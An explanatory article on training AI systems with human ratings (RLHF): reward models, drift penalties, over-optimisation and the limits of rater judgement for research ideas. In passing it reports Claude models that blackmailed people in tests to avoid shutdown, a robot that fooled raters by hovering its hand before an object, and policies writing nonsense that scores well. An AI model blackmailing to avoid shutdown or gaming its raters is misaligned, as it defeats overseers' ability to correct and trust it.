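# Human ratings as a training signal for open-ended goals, and the limits of subjective judgement

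## How human ratings train an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People rate samples of the system's work, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of work they rate highly. Developers of the best-known chat assistants adopted the method in the early 2020s to make answers more helpful. Researchers have since applied it to goals that are much harder to judge, such as good scientific research.

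*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a small academic project, trains a model to generate research ideas using the same method as far larger projects. The team took 400 requests for research ideas that users had sent to an online service and had five language models write 2,000 ideas in reply, five per request. Two PhD researchers each scored all 2,000 from −2 (dislike) to 2 (like), without knowing which model had written which idea. For each researcher, the team built a program to predict that person's scores, then used its predictions to train a small language model to produce ideas with high predicted scores more often. Each researcher then compared 30 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair from the model tailored to them and the other from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. One researcher preferred the tailored model's idea 19 times and the other 17 times. Chance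 could plausibly produce either result, so this is weak evidence that the ideas improved.

The AI system being trained to write ideas is called the *policy*. Given a request, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to each possible idea. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces some work, a program computes a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's internal weights to make high-reward work more probable. Gu and colleagues had the policy write eight ideas for each request and compared each idea's reward with the average of the eight. Training made ideas above the average more likely and ideas below it less likely. If all eight earned the same reward, that group had no effect on the policy. This stage uses no model answers, so whatever the policy learns about good research comes through one number per idea and depends heavily on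 the source of that number.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put the method into the form that most later work follows. A policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game while people compared short clips of its behaviour. At the same time, a second model learned to predict those comparisons and supplied the policy's reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to language models that summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make a general assistant, InstructGPT.

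The training loop begins with *human ratings*. A rating is a person's score for one piece of the policy's work, or a choice between two pieces. Contractors who compared the robot clips needed three to five seconds a pair. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. This is an efficient way to gather choices, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise choices. Ratings can also come from existing records. *LDC* (2024), an early attempt to train a generator of research ideas, took novelty scores from peer reviews where the reviewers had given them and used a language model to fill in the missing scores.

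Trainers next build a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and then scores the policy's work in people's place. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Using a reward model reduces the number of ratings people have to give. In the research-ideas project, the policy wrote eight ideas for each of 48 requests in every step of reinforcement learning, or 384 ideas per step. Six steps therefore needed more scores than either researcher gave in the entire project. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a reward model reduces the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand.

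Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores as the reward. After a while, the trainers collect new ratings of the updated policy's output, refit the reward model and continue training. When Christiano and colleagues skipped this step on the video game Pong, a policy whose reward model had seen only early play sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model is least accurate on work unlike the work people rated, and training moves the policy toward such work. But new ratings cost money, and not every project buys many. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from versions of the policy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and Gu and colleagues collected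 their scores once and then froze the reward models.

### Scores and choices

Trainers can ask a rater to score ideas or to choose between them. Choices show only how the rater ranks the ideas, so a researcher who thinks all five ideas for a request are hopeless can express this only with scores, such as −2 for each.

People use rating scales differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and then, after two days' rest, pick the better painting in each pair. The specialists studied reference paintings for each score level beforehand and could look at them again at any time. Even so, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one specialist to 81% for another. They worked in three panels on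 different kinds of painting, so some of the spread in averages may come from the paintings. When the team converted the scores into implied choices over the same pairs, all five members of a panel agreed on 29% of pairs, compared with 42% when they chose directly. Christiano and colleagues had found the same problem in their work with robots and gave it as their main reason for asking people for comparisons instead of scores.

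Direct choices also took more time. The painting specialists spent about 108 hours comparing paintings and 7 hours scoring them. A ranking based on choices also has no fixed units, so it can place one landscape above another without showing whether either is any good, or how landscapes compare with figure paintings. Zhao and colleagues used both methods. The choices set the order, and the scores on which the specialists agreed most set the scale.

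Another way around the problem is to use only the order of the scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this with a method called R4. A person watches clips of a simulated robot and sorts them into ordered classes, such as bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2). At each training step, the program draws one clip from each class, adds up the rewards that the current reward model gives each clip, and ranks the clips by total reward. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average squared difference between rank and class. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is two thirds. Because ranks change in whole-number jumps, they provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses a smoothed version that changes gradually with the rewards. The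 person doesn't have to decide how much better "good" is than "neutral", and two clips in the same class may earn different rewards, whereas an older method of learning from ratings pushes every clip in a class towards the same value.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated control tasks against the older rating method and three methods that learn from choices, using ratings that a program generated from each task's known reward. R4 learned faster than all four other methods on three tasks and finished with a higher return on four. One rating counted the same as one comparison, although a comparison requires watching two clips, so the test if anything favoured the methods that learn from choices. Eight volunteers then rated clips using as many classes as they liked. They used from 4 to 12 classes, some containing a single clip, and R4 still beat the older rating method on both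 tasks tried. But each volunteer had separate reward models, so the study did not test what happens when trainers pool ratings from people whose scales differ, which was the difficulty with the painting specialists.

Gu and colleagues also kept each person's scores separate. They trained their reward models mainly to rank the ideas within a request, and gave less weight to matching the exact scores.

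### From choices to a reward

Turning choices into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every piece of work has a hidden worth, r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

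The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If plan A has a reward of 2 and plan B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the chance of preferring A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore notes that this way of fitting a reward model needs no absolute reward labels. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that human-written answers had an average reward of 0.

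People do behave roughly this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their first choices. They gave the same verdict 68% of the time. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. This fits the curve, which predicts that choices between nearly equal answers are close to random. But when one answer is far better, the curve overestimates people's accuracy, predicting that they choose correctly almost every time. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time.

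To fit the reward model, trainers adjust its weights, θ, to make this loss as small as they can:

$$L(\theta) = -\operatorname{average}\, \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the request, y_w is the piece of work the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. The inner bracket is the reward model's margin in favour of the person's choice. The logistic function turns this margin into the probability the model assigned to that choice, and the negative logarithm gives a loss that shrinks as that probability rises. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, each person who picks A adds 0.31 to the total loss and each person who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards is about 1. A wider gap would reduce the loss from the 73 by less than it increased the loss from the other 27.

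Training on comparisons treats the share of raters who prefer A as a measure of how much better A is. The two can differ, as an example from Casper and colleagues shows. Raters always value work of type A at 1. Work of type B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, while average scores would favour B by 4 to 1. Research plans could fit this pattern if A were a safe extension of known work and B an odd idea whose point most reviewers miss.

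### The penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the trainers could simply have the policy maximise its score. Most add a second term. The policy, π, trains to maximise

$$\operatorname{average}\left( r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

over requests x and its own outputs y. The first term is the reward model's score. The second compares how probable the output is under the policy now with how probable it was under the starting model, before reinforcement learning began. If training has made a certain plan ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the plan loses 0.23 of its reward. A plan that scores 2 then counts for 1.77, and a plan that scores 1.9 and was equally likely all along comes out ahead. Averaged over outputs, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler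 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the literature usually speaks of the KL penalty. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in a further term that rewards ordinary prediction of internet text, so that the assistant would not get worse at other language tasks.

Stiennon and colleagues say the drift penalty has two purposes: it stops the policy from settling on one kind of answer and repeating it, and it keeps the policy's work close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its predictions are most reliable. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without the penalty often end up writing nonsense that scores well. This is an extreme form of *over-optimisation*, training past the point where a higher reward still means better work. But the penalty depends only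 on how far the policy has moved, so it is the same whether the policy has moved towards better research plans or worse ones.

Gu and colleagues set the penalty to zero and protected the reward in two other ways. Before the reward model scored an idea, another language model rewrote it in plain words so that persuasive phrasing could not raise the score. A separate model graded the idea against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria covering faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and low grades reduced the reward. The rubric grader made a large difference in a test where a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the researcher and supplied the ratings used to train the reward model. Terra compared ideas from policies trained with and without the grader, and preferred those from the policy trained with it in 69 of 76 pairs, even though a reward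 model trained on Terra's ratings had supplied the reward for both.

### Three quantities and two gaps

That last result makes sense only if a rater's taste differs from a model of that taste. Three quantities describe any piece of work. The first is its value by the *true goal*, which is what the trainers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The second is the rating a person gives it. The third is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and the policy's training uses only this one.

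The difference between a reward model's prediction and the actual rating can be called the *prediction gap*. Trainers can measure it by holding back some ratings and checking the reward model against them. The reward models for the two PhD researchers put 77% and 80% of held-back pairs in the same order as the researcher had. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72% of choices by the contractors who had supplied their training data and 70% of choices by other contractors, close to the 73% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. More ratings and larger reward models narrow the gap, but people's own inconsistency limits how far it can narrow.

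The *judgement gap* is the difference between the rating and the true goal. Nobody knows how large it is for the research ideas. Gu and colleagues aimed to match each researcher's taste, and the researcher's verdict is final for that aim. If the aim is good science, somebody has to carry out the studies, as they acknowledge, and nobody has. Their final test, in which the researchers chose between ideas, cannot measure the gap because the same people were answering the same question. Casper and colleagues argue that this problem applies to the method in general, since human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so an error in one tends to recur in the other.

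Someone with better judgement than the raters can sometimes reveal the difference between what raters like and what is good. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project whose policy wrote summaries that the hired raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. In their own project, they gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the raters came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% at which the researchers agreed with one another. This worked because the researchers could recognise a good summary. When an expert scores research plans at the edge of a field, nobody can check the scores in the same way.

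Adding more experts does not necessarily help either. Averaging their ratings cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a *shared error*, a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Shared error can also be hard to tell from shared knowledge. In the research-ideas project, the reward model built from the second researcher's scores ordered the first researcher's pairs correctly 75% of the time, nearly as often as the model built from the first researcher's own scores. The two researchers clearly have something in common, but the ratings alone cannot show whether it is an understanding of what makes research good or a liking for ideas of a certain kind.

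### From checkable to hard to supervise

The size of the judgement gap depends on the task. An *open-ended goal*, such as good research, is one with no agreed test of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that human judgement can be good even without clear criteria. Most people cannot define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one at once. The paper reserves the term *hard-to-supervise* for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

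Some tasks are *checkable*, meaning that anyone can test the result without relying on opinion. Code, for example, can be checked with a unit test, a short program that tests whether a piece of code gives the right output, and trainers can take the reward from the test instead of from raters. Summaries are harder to check. A reader can compare a summary with the original but may still miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with as much time as they wanted. A short story has no original to compare it with. But much of the point of a story is its effect on readers, so a reader's rating is close to the true goal, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the tasks that are easy to supervise.

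A research plan is hard to rate because its value depends on what the study would find and what others would then do with it, and the rater sees neither. Rating it takes *research judgement*, the ability to tell which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists often call this research taste. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, including choosing its directions, among the important tasks that are hard to supervise. The pace of a whole science is even harder to rate, because no single piece of work represents it. A rater would have to weigh thousands of results, many of unknown importance, and guess how fast the field would have moved otherwise.

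Researchers propose four main ways to train AI systems when human judgement is weak. Defenders of human ratings would keep using them, with better raters and clearer instructions, arguing that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. Sceptics expect this to produce work that only looks good, and would prefer to train on tasks that people can judge well and rely on the skill carrying over to other tasks. Others would replace ratings with an *outcome reward*, which is based on what happens later, such as an experiment's result or a paper's citations. Proponents of scalable oversight would help people judge, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by having AI systems argue over the work's flaws in front of a person.

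## The case for training on human judgement

Defenders of human ratings point out that people can recognise good work that they could neither produce nor define. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. To write a reward for it, a programmer would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple attempt would often reward something the programmer did not want. Anyone who eats eggs can tell whether the robot succeeded, and can rate the result without explaining their judgement. Developers can therefore use ratings to train a system towards a goal that no formula captures.

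In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on training on human judgement, with two stated assumptions. One is that a model can learn what people want from their feedback, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The other is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. If both hold, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves, whereas copying human demonstrations rarely takes a system far beyond human skill. Leike and colleagues wanted to allow for results like AlphaGo's Move 37, a move in a 2016 Go match that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour.

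### From backflips to chat assistants

In the first well-known demonstration, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. They had no formula for a backflip, so they trained the robot by comparing clips of its movements. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but for most of their other tests they hired contractors, who knew nothing about the method and had only a sentence or two describing each task.

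Those tests used tasks with a known score, which the team hid from the policy and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the policy did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score rose only when the policy overtook one. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The method worked best when people could quickly tell which clip was better.

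Summaries were a harder test, since people disagree about what makes a good one. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of six qualities, including accuracy and clarity, and told them there was no fixed rule for weighing one against another. The team employed about 80 contractors and collected nearly 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on these comparisons to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because raters liked longer summaries and the models learned to write them. For the largest model trained on ratings, correcting for length lowered the preference from 70% to 65%.

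The same project compared human ratings with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. ROUGE scores matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitating models. On pairs from the model trained on ratings, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. When the team selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected with the reward model.

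InstructGPT brought the method into a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People who had not rated answers for training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model still made up facts, but less often. Its training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used for GPT-3, so OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities the model already had. If that is right, ratings could improve a model's research ideas only if the model sometimes produced good ones for raters to choose.

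Human ratings are now one of several sources of reward. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) note that training with automatic checks has led to large performance gains in mathematics and code. Ratings remain a standard method for subjective tasks, though language models now do some of the rating that people once did. For example, people may write a list of principles and have a model compare answers against it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with Claude models that, in tests, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. The company used example answers, new training prompts and machine-generated data for a reward model. In such cases people still set the goal, but they do so more through principles and examples than by rating each answer.

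### Why judging may be easier than doing

Leike is the best-known defender of the claim that judging is easier than doing. He co-wrote the 2017 robot paper and the InstructGPT paper, led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) calls the claim "a very general principle" and gives examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of formal problems, including sudoku, has solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. Companies spend far less time evaluating an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, yet promotions and firings would be close to random if these evaluations carried no information.

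Some tasks are at least as hard to check as to do. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check what a pill contains without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood that market. Leike and colleagues also make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it. They expect checking to be the easier task again if the system must also explain its answer, but an explanation may not always be available. Leike's 2022 essay discusses a hypothetical system that can predict how a new drug will affect the body but cannot explain why. People would need trials to find out whether the drug was safe, and even those could miss side effects that take years to appear.

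Academic research falls between these groups. Leike calls it notoriously difficult to evaluate but still counts it as support, citing NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper there typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Even so, separate committees agree on which papers to accept more often than they would by chance. But the reviewers read finished papers with results, so the evidence is weaker for judging research ideas.

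Leike also argues that human science depends on the same principle. If alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. The argument is a good one for research as a whole. But scientists often recognise important work only after others have repeated it or built on it for years, and a rater with an hour to judge a two-page plan has no such evidence to use.

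The essay acknowledges that judging gets harder when the producer is trying to deceive the judge. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the code. Judging is also harder without feedback from the world. If a program might be malicious, the reviewer cannot simply run it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

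In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk, Leike predicted that training on unaided human feedback would start to fail once systems took on tasks that people could not reliably evaluate. Asked about large human institutions, he gave economic policy as an example of something that perhaps nobody has a good system for judging. The pace of a whole science may be similarly hard to judge.

By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, but *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much of a year's work at Anthropic. Leike accepts that research judgement could become a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably, but he gives two reasons not to despair. People will still be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher at about human level. A system with poor judgement could also make up for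 it by trying many projects, keeping the most interesting findings and repeating those experiments several times. People would then judge results, which they do better than judging ideas. This approach would waste many experiments, which may be acceptable when each takes a day on a computer but is much less so when each takes years in a clinic.

### How independent mistakes average out

Individual raters are often wrong, but a group of them can be much more reliable. Suppose that one of two research plans is better and each rater picks it 65% of the time. With nine raters, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

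$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.65^{k}\, 0.35^{9-k} \approx 0.83$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k of the nine pick the better plan. Three raters would be right about 72% of the time and 25 raters about 94%. The calculation assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make the next person more likely to make it. If all nine always chose the same plan, the majority would be right only 65% of the time, and shared errors bring a real group closer to that case.

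Stiennon and colleagues compared raters' judgements of summaries with their own. On pairs that several raters had judged, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the raters' mistakes were independent, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. But researchers make mistakes too. If every pair were equally hard and every rater and researcher were right 83% of the time, independent mistakes would lead a single rater to agree with a researcher on 72% of pairs, as observed. The majority of three would then agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. So the raters' mistakes look largely independent of one another, although this comparison cannot reveal any mistakes they shared with the researchers.

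The team usually collected one rating per pair and spent the money on rating more pairs. A reward model averages out some of the errors itself, because it is fitted to thousands of ratings and no single mistake affects it much. Low-confidence ratings were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

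### Stopping early and asking again

More accurate ratings do not prevent over-optimisation, because the policy trains against a model of the ratings. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one early reward model, relaxing the drift penalty to let some move further from their starting point than others. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary of it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

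The usual answer is to pause training when the work stops improving and collect fresh ratings before continuing. This takes a lot of expert time if the work is a research plan. Ye and Benton, of Stanford and Anthropic, studied how to train this way with fewer expert reviews. They considered cases where experts can judge the work well but only have time to review a small part of it.

The experiment used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to turn a proposal for an alignment research project into a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for someone else to carry out in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers.

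A stronger language model served as the expert. This was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed review of each piece and then gave a score from 0 to 100. For the plans, a score of 50 meant work at the level of a median alignment researcher, and 100 meant work at the level of a world-class one. The reward model started as a copy of the policy's model, so it was a weaker judge than the expert.

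Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on around 100,000 of the expert's scores, far more than a human expert could supply. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured what percentage of these gains each method that used fewer expert scores recovered.

A reward model given only the expert's grading instructions helped at first, but over-optimisation began within a few hundred training steps. Ye and Benton found this damage hard to undo, so in the experiments with rubrics they paused training every 50 steps, had the expert score 100 new samples, and updated the reward model if the scores had clearly fallen. In other experiments, they retrained the reward model on new expert reviews at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps.

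| What the reward model learned from | Stories: share of the gain recovered | Research plans: share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on the expert's reviews, updated during training | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on the expert's written reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

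Retraining on the reviews was clearly the best method. Rubrics required few resources, but for research plans they did no better than the grading instructions alone. In both tasks, most of the benefit came from the first update.

In a further test, Ye and Benton retrained the original story-writing policy from the start, using reward models saved at different stages. The policy did not recover the full gain with a reward model that had seen only the untrained policy's stories, but it did with reward models that had also learned from reviews of later stories. The evidence that fresh reviews matter is weaker for research plans, where over-optimisation was more sudden and later updates often failed to bring the reward model much closer to the expert. The full recovery for research plans may therefore be due in good part to the large first batch of reviews.

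Written feedback also made a large difference. In the story setting, Ye and Benton trained another reward model to predict the expert's scores without seeing the reviews, using as many samples as the method that used the most. Each update brought the reward model back into line with the expert, but its predictions became inaccurate again on the policy's next stories, and over-optimisation set in within 200 steps. When they instead gave the reward model the expert's comments without any scores, it recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as it did from the same number of full reviews.

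A likely reason is that a score carries very little information. A story that gets 60 might have a dull plot or a confusing ending, and the reward model has to infer which from other stories and their scores. If it rewards a feature that merely tends to accompany high scores, the policy will learn to produce that feature. A written review identifies the fault. However, the reward model trained on reviews also wrote a critique before scoring a story, while the scores-only model produced a number directly. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the information in the reviews.

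Even the methods that need fewer expert reviews still need thousands. The smaller of the two successful runs on research plans used 3,000 expert reviews before reinforcement learning began and 1,500 more at each update. If a human expert spent half an hour on each plan, the first batch alone would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year. A group of experts could share this work, but they would differ from one another in ways that a single language model does not. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their stand-in simplifies real expert preferences. They also ran each method only once or twice.

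The experiment treated the scores from Opus 4.5, the stand-in for human raters, as the truth, so it measured the prediction gap but not the judgement gap. Opus 4.5 also knew more than Haiku 4.5, the policy it was judging, whereas judging is difficult for human raters when the policy knows more than they do. Nobody carried out the experiments that Haiku 4.5 planned, so a plan that Opus 4.5 scored at 80 may have been no more useful than one it scored at 60.

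## The case that ratings reward work that only looks good

Sceptics of human ratings often cite a failure from the project that produced the backflip. The team also tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge video of its attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

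The robot could mislead raters without intending to. Policies in this project began by acting at random. Some movements happened to put the hand in front of the object, raters liked how they looked, and training made them more common. More raters would not have helped, since they would all have watched the same video from the same angle. The team could correct this shared error because they had another way to find out where the hand was.

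### How hidden faults survive training

Sceptics argue that raters make some of the same mistakes because they have similar training and see the same parts of the work. Training makes highly rated work more common, whatever the reason for the rating. Faults that raters notice lower the rating and gradually disappear from the policy's work, but a fault that they all miss goes unpenalised, and training will spread it if it makes the work more attractive. The faults that remain are therefore mostly ones that raters cannot see.

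Suppose a batch of research plans contains 100 faults and reviewers can spot 80 of them. Training removes 75 of the 80 and none of the other 20. The new plans have only 25 faults, so they are much better. But the reviewers can see only five of these, and would conclude that training had removed 94% of the faults when it had removed 75%. If some hidden faults also make a plan look better, training will raise the number of hidden faults above 20 and the reviewers will not notice.

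Random mistakes do much less harm than mistakes most people share. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, because the random labels are spread over all ten digits and the correct digit is still slightly more common than any other. But if most people mistake a certain kind of 7 for a 1, the classifier will learn to label it a 1.

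The argument is strongest for tasks where looking good is easier than being good. A policy may be unable to plan a real scientific advance, but it can write a plan with a fashionable method and a confident tone. The argument is weaker for a task like scrambling an egg, where the easiest way to convince someone you have done it is usually to do it.

### What selection does to the best-rated piece

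A simple model shows how much of a high rating is likely to be real. A policy writes 100 research plans, and the trainers keep the one with the highest rating. Each rating, R, is the sum of the plan's true quality, Q, and an error, E:

$$R = Q + E$$

Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, so a plan with a quality of 2 is two standard deviations better than average. The error has a standard deviation of s, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²).

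The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's average rating is therefore 2.51 × √(1 + s²). Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in ratings, and on average it makes up the same share of the winner's rating. This gives

$$\text{average quality of the winner} = \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

For the best of 10,000 plans, 3.85 replaces 2.51.

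| Standard deviation of the error | Best of 100: rating | Best of 100: true quality | Best of 10,000: rating | Best of 10,000: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

When quality and error vary equally, half of the winning plan's rating is real quality, but that share falls to a tenth when the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality. In the second case, the trainers end up with a plan that has a rating of 7.9 and a quality of 0.8, although the best plan in the pile probably has a quality of about 2.5.

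Averaging the ratings of nine people whose errors are independent would cut the error's standard deviation from 3 to 1 and raise the winner's quality from 0.79 to 1.77. If all nine made the same error, the winner's quality would stay at 0.79.

But in this model, the winner is better than the average plan in every row, and searching through more plans improves it further. The overestimate also grows, from 7.1 to 11.0 in the bottom row. On these assumptions, training on ratings wastes effort and makes people overconfident, but it still produces better research plans. To show that such training could fail to improve plans, or make them worse, the sceptic has to assume a different kind of error.

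### When harder selection stops helping

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied which kinds of error have this effect. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

Extreme values are much more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of gains and losses on financial markets, than under a normal one. If rating errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, an extremely high rating almost always comes from one huge error on a piece of ordinary quality. As trainers require higher ratings to keep a piece, they end up selecting for error alone, and the average quality of the work they keep falls back to the average of all the work.

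The drift penalty may not prevent this. Suppose one output in a million from the starting policy is nonsense that the reward model scores at 1,000, while ordinary outputs score about 0. A policy that produces the nonsense 1% of the time has an average reward of about 10. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.008. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average to 10 would take a divergence of at least 50, and the penalty would be 5. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. These policies behave almost exactly like the starting policy, so their work is hardly any better. When errors are independent of quality and not heavy-tailed, relaxing the penalty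 keeps improving the work.

To find out which case applies in practice, the team tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored random strings of text and 16,000 passages from a chat model, then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The scores for the chat model's passages looked close to normal, though one set of random strings gave an unclear result. The best string from the search was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, for a gain of about 0.02 in average reward. This also suggests that the errors are not heavy-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings.

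These tests provide little evidence about the judgement gap, because they measured reward models, not people. A researcher who scores ideas from −2 to 2 cannot make a huge error on that scale. But limiting the scale has a drawback, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading system. If its reward is capped, the system has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. The value of research is plausibly heavy-tailed too, since a few discoveries matter more than thousands of ordinary papers. On a five-point scale, a solid study and a breakthrough may both get a 2.

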